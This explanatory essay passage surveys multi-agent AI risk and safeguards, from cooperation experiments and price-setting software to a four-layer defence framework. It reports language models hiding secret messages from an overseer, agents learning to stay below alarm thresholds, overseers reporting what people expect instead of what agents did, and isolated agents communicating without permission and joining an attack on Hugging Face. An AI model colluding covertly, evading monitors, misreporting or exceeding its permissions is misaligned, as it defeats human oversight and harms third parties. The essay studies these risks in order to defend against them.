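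Competition doesn't always select for bad behaviour. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of language models played a cooperation game over several generations, and each generation could inherit the last one's successful strategies. Claude models cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 models started around 70% and declined, and Gemini models were often below 60%. This large difference between models is some evidence against Critch's view that it hardly matters who takes each step, though the models are old and the game was simple.

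### Collusion without a meeting

The clearest real case of collusion involves narrow systems. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that sets prices automatically. Hammond and colleagues report that the stations' margins over wholesale prices rose by 9% where they had competitors, and by 28% in markets with only two stations. At 28%, a margin of 10 cents a litre would become 12.8 cents.

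In the original study, Stephanie Assad and her colleagues found that margins in these two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted the software. This points to collusion, because better demand forecasts should have helped a single adopter too. The researchers had to infer adoption from pricing patterns, so the exact figures are less certain.

Pricing programs can learn to collude by watching each other's prices, without exchanging messages. Language models could also collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. In a 2024 experiment, researchers told one model to pass a secret to another while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 never. The models had no special training for this, and they did better when they shared knowledge that the overseer lacked. Because the researchers asked for the secret messages,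 the experiment doesn't show whether models would choose to collude on their own.

METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated without permission during a test in July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents all belonged to one developer, so the incident is weaker evidence of how specialists with different owners would behave in a market.

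### Errors that travel

Mistakes can spread between agents even if they don't collude. To test this, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite whether it could still answer factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% each time. A newer model would probably lose less, but a reader who saw only the final version couldn't tell what was missing.

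Attacks can spread faster than mistakes. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which a single malicious image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents, because each affected agent passed it on in routine exchanges. If the number of affected agents doubles every round, it grows from one to about a million in 20 rounds.

When several AI agents contribute to an error, it may be impossible to say who is responsible. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent orders a drug from a supplier's agent, which relies on a third company's agent to translate the label, and a patient gets the wrong dose. The developers may say they couldn't have foreseen the error, and the hospital may say it had no reason to doubt the label. If both are right, a court may hold nobody liable.

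If several companies are liable, courts can already apply joint and several liability, which lets the patient recover the full amount from any one of them and leaves the companies to divide the bill. Tomašev and colleagues propose going further by treating a group of agents somewhat like a company, which is liable as a whole for what its employees do together. But somebody would first have to decide which agents belonged to the group, and who would pay if it had no money.

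### Dangerous without being general

A narrow system can be dangerous by itself if someone misuses it. AI tools for designing proteins are useful for developing medicines and can't do most other kinds of work. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that these tools could also produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that some DNA suppliers' screening software missed. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so it's unclear how many would have been harmful.

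Rules that apply only to general systems can miss dangerous specialised tools. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places special duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties would normally not cover a protein-design tool, however dangerous it might be if misused, because it isn't general. Aguirre's proposals also regulate narrow systems more lightly, except in virology.

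Testing systems one at a time leaves another gap. Hammond and colleagues point out that someone could divide a cyberattack or a dangerous chemical synthesis into harmless-looking steps and give each to a different model, and every model might still pass its own safety test. Rules based on the harmful result can close part of this gap. For instance, a DNA supplier can screen its orders without knowing whether a customer used a narrow model, a general one or no AI at all.

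### How rivals protect us

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on decentralised AI, argues that people worry too little about a world with one dominant AI system instead of many. That system would be a single point of failure and an irresistible target for attackers. The organisation running it would attract ruthless people who want control. Rival powers might attack first if they expected the system to take over.

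The post also argues that many competing groups will test AI more thoroughly than one organisation can. The public often finds problems in released models that the companies' own testers missed. This is a good argument for outside testing, but a dominant company could also invite outside testers. Rivals, however, can publish what they find without the company's permission.

Having more developers also raises the chance that at least one of them fails. If each independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, 100 developers have a 63% chance of at least one. If a failure harms only that developer's customers, we may still prefer 100 developers, because all of them are very unlikely to fail at once. But if any one failure could start a pandemic, the 63% chance of at least one matters more. The Foresight post accepts that spreading powerful biological and cyber tools widely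 could give many groups the means to threaten civilisation.

Having many systems therefore works best where people can contain the damage. The seL4 operating-system core does this inside a single computer by letting each component use only the memory and other components it has permission to access. An attacker who takes over one component doesn't automatically control the rest.

### When the checkers agree

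Drexler argued that people could use even very capable AI systems they didn't trust, as long as the systems couldn't collude. Collusion gets harder as systems become more numerous and more varied in their knowledge and roles. People can also stop the systems from communicating, and reward some of them for finding faults in the others' work. The systems would then have to arrive at the same lie without planning it together to deceive the user.

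Hammond and colleagues report that very few studies have tested how well such arrangements resist collusion. They also describe a subtler failure, in which an overseer learns to predict what a person expects to hear about an agent's work instead of reporting what the agent did.

Checking can also fail without collusion if the checkers have the same blind spots. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time, or one in every 1,000. But if they share a base model that always misses the same 8% of faults, at least 80 in every 1,000 will get past all three, and adding a hundred more copies of the model won't catch those 80.

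People may not notice when the checkers share a mistake, because the checkers look just as confident as when they are right. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that in a system where every agent has the same weaknesses, failure "presents as successful corroboration". Hospital staff might see three approvals for the wrong dose and feel safer than they would with one.

Buying the checkers from different companies should help, though perhaps less than expected, because developers train their models on much of the same data. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Where a very different kind of checker exists, such as a proof checker or a laboratory test, it is more likely to catch errors that language models miss.

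### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough for a large network of agents, so they propose four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | limited access, deposits, automatic halts |
| Safety of each agent | admit only agents that meet minimum standards | resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop the agent |
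| Monitoring | find problems that the first two layers miss | live tracking, human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | enforce the rules from outside | liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The market layer would give each agent an identity tied to a legal owner, and require a deposit before the agent took on risky work. An agent caught cheating would lose the deposit. If an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating and the market caught one cheat in 20, the deposit would have to be more than $20,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit that large might exclude small companies. The market could also slow or stop trading when activity surged, as stock exchanges do.

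Safety checks take time and computing power, so the safest agents may lose business to careless ones, the same problem Critch describes. Tomašev and colleagues propose countering this with safety certificates that let an agent charge more. This would work only if customers valued the certificates and inspectors could estimate the risks, which is hard for complicated tasks.

In the second layer, stopping an agent takes more than switching it off. It may have handed parts of its job to other agents, so overseers need a record of where the work went. They also need a safe way to restart it if it turns out to have done nothing wrong.

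Monitoring has to work at the agents' speed. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes real-time systems that follow an agent's behaviour, flag anything unusual, and stop the agent or call in a person. Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. To catch collusion like that of the petrol stations, monitors would have to watch prices as well as messages.

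Regulators would handle what the market can't, such as compensating victims and preventing one owner from controlling too many agents. Insurers could charge more for riskier agents or refuse to cover them. But all this needs some central infrastructure, and whoever took control of it could turn off the safeguards or use them against rivals.

If each of the four layers missed 10% of dangerous events and the failures were independent, only one event in 10,000 would get through. Tomašev and colleagues require the layers to fail for largely different reasons. That may be hard, because they also want AI to help judge completed work, monitor the market and test its defences. If one base model does all three jobs, a single blind spot could weaken several layers.

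### Can agent markets be sealed off?

The most demanding part of the plan is separating agent markets from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check their payments, messages and code before these affected the real world. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a market is valuable because it can affect the world, and that each channel that makes it useful can also let harm out. They therefore prefer a partly open market with guarded channels to a fully sealed one.

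Many agents already work outside any such market. Coding agents, for example, publish directly on GitHub. Amplifying counted 136.1 million pieces of their work there, and one person spending a minute on each would need about 1,100 working years to check them all. Software companies could find 1,100 people to do this in a year, but a minute isn't long enough to understand a large change to a program, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 11,000 working years.

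Tomašev and colleagues designed their framework for a future network, not today's, and they recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses. Agents that one organisation runs for itself are a realistic place to begin. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers such systems, in which the organisation governs all the agents and can decide what each may access. Even enforcing those limits takes careful engineering, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents showed in July.

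An open market of agents with different owners would be much harder to seal. Owners who found the approved channels slow could keep their agents outside them, and a country with strict rules could lose business to one without them. For agents already on the internet, guarding the places where they can do serious damage would be more practical. A bank can hold an unusually large transfer until a person approves it, and a software project can refuse code that nobody has reviewed. These checks can work even if the agent has never joined an approved market.
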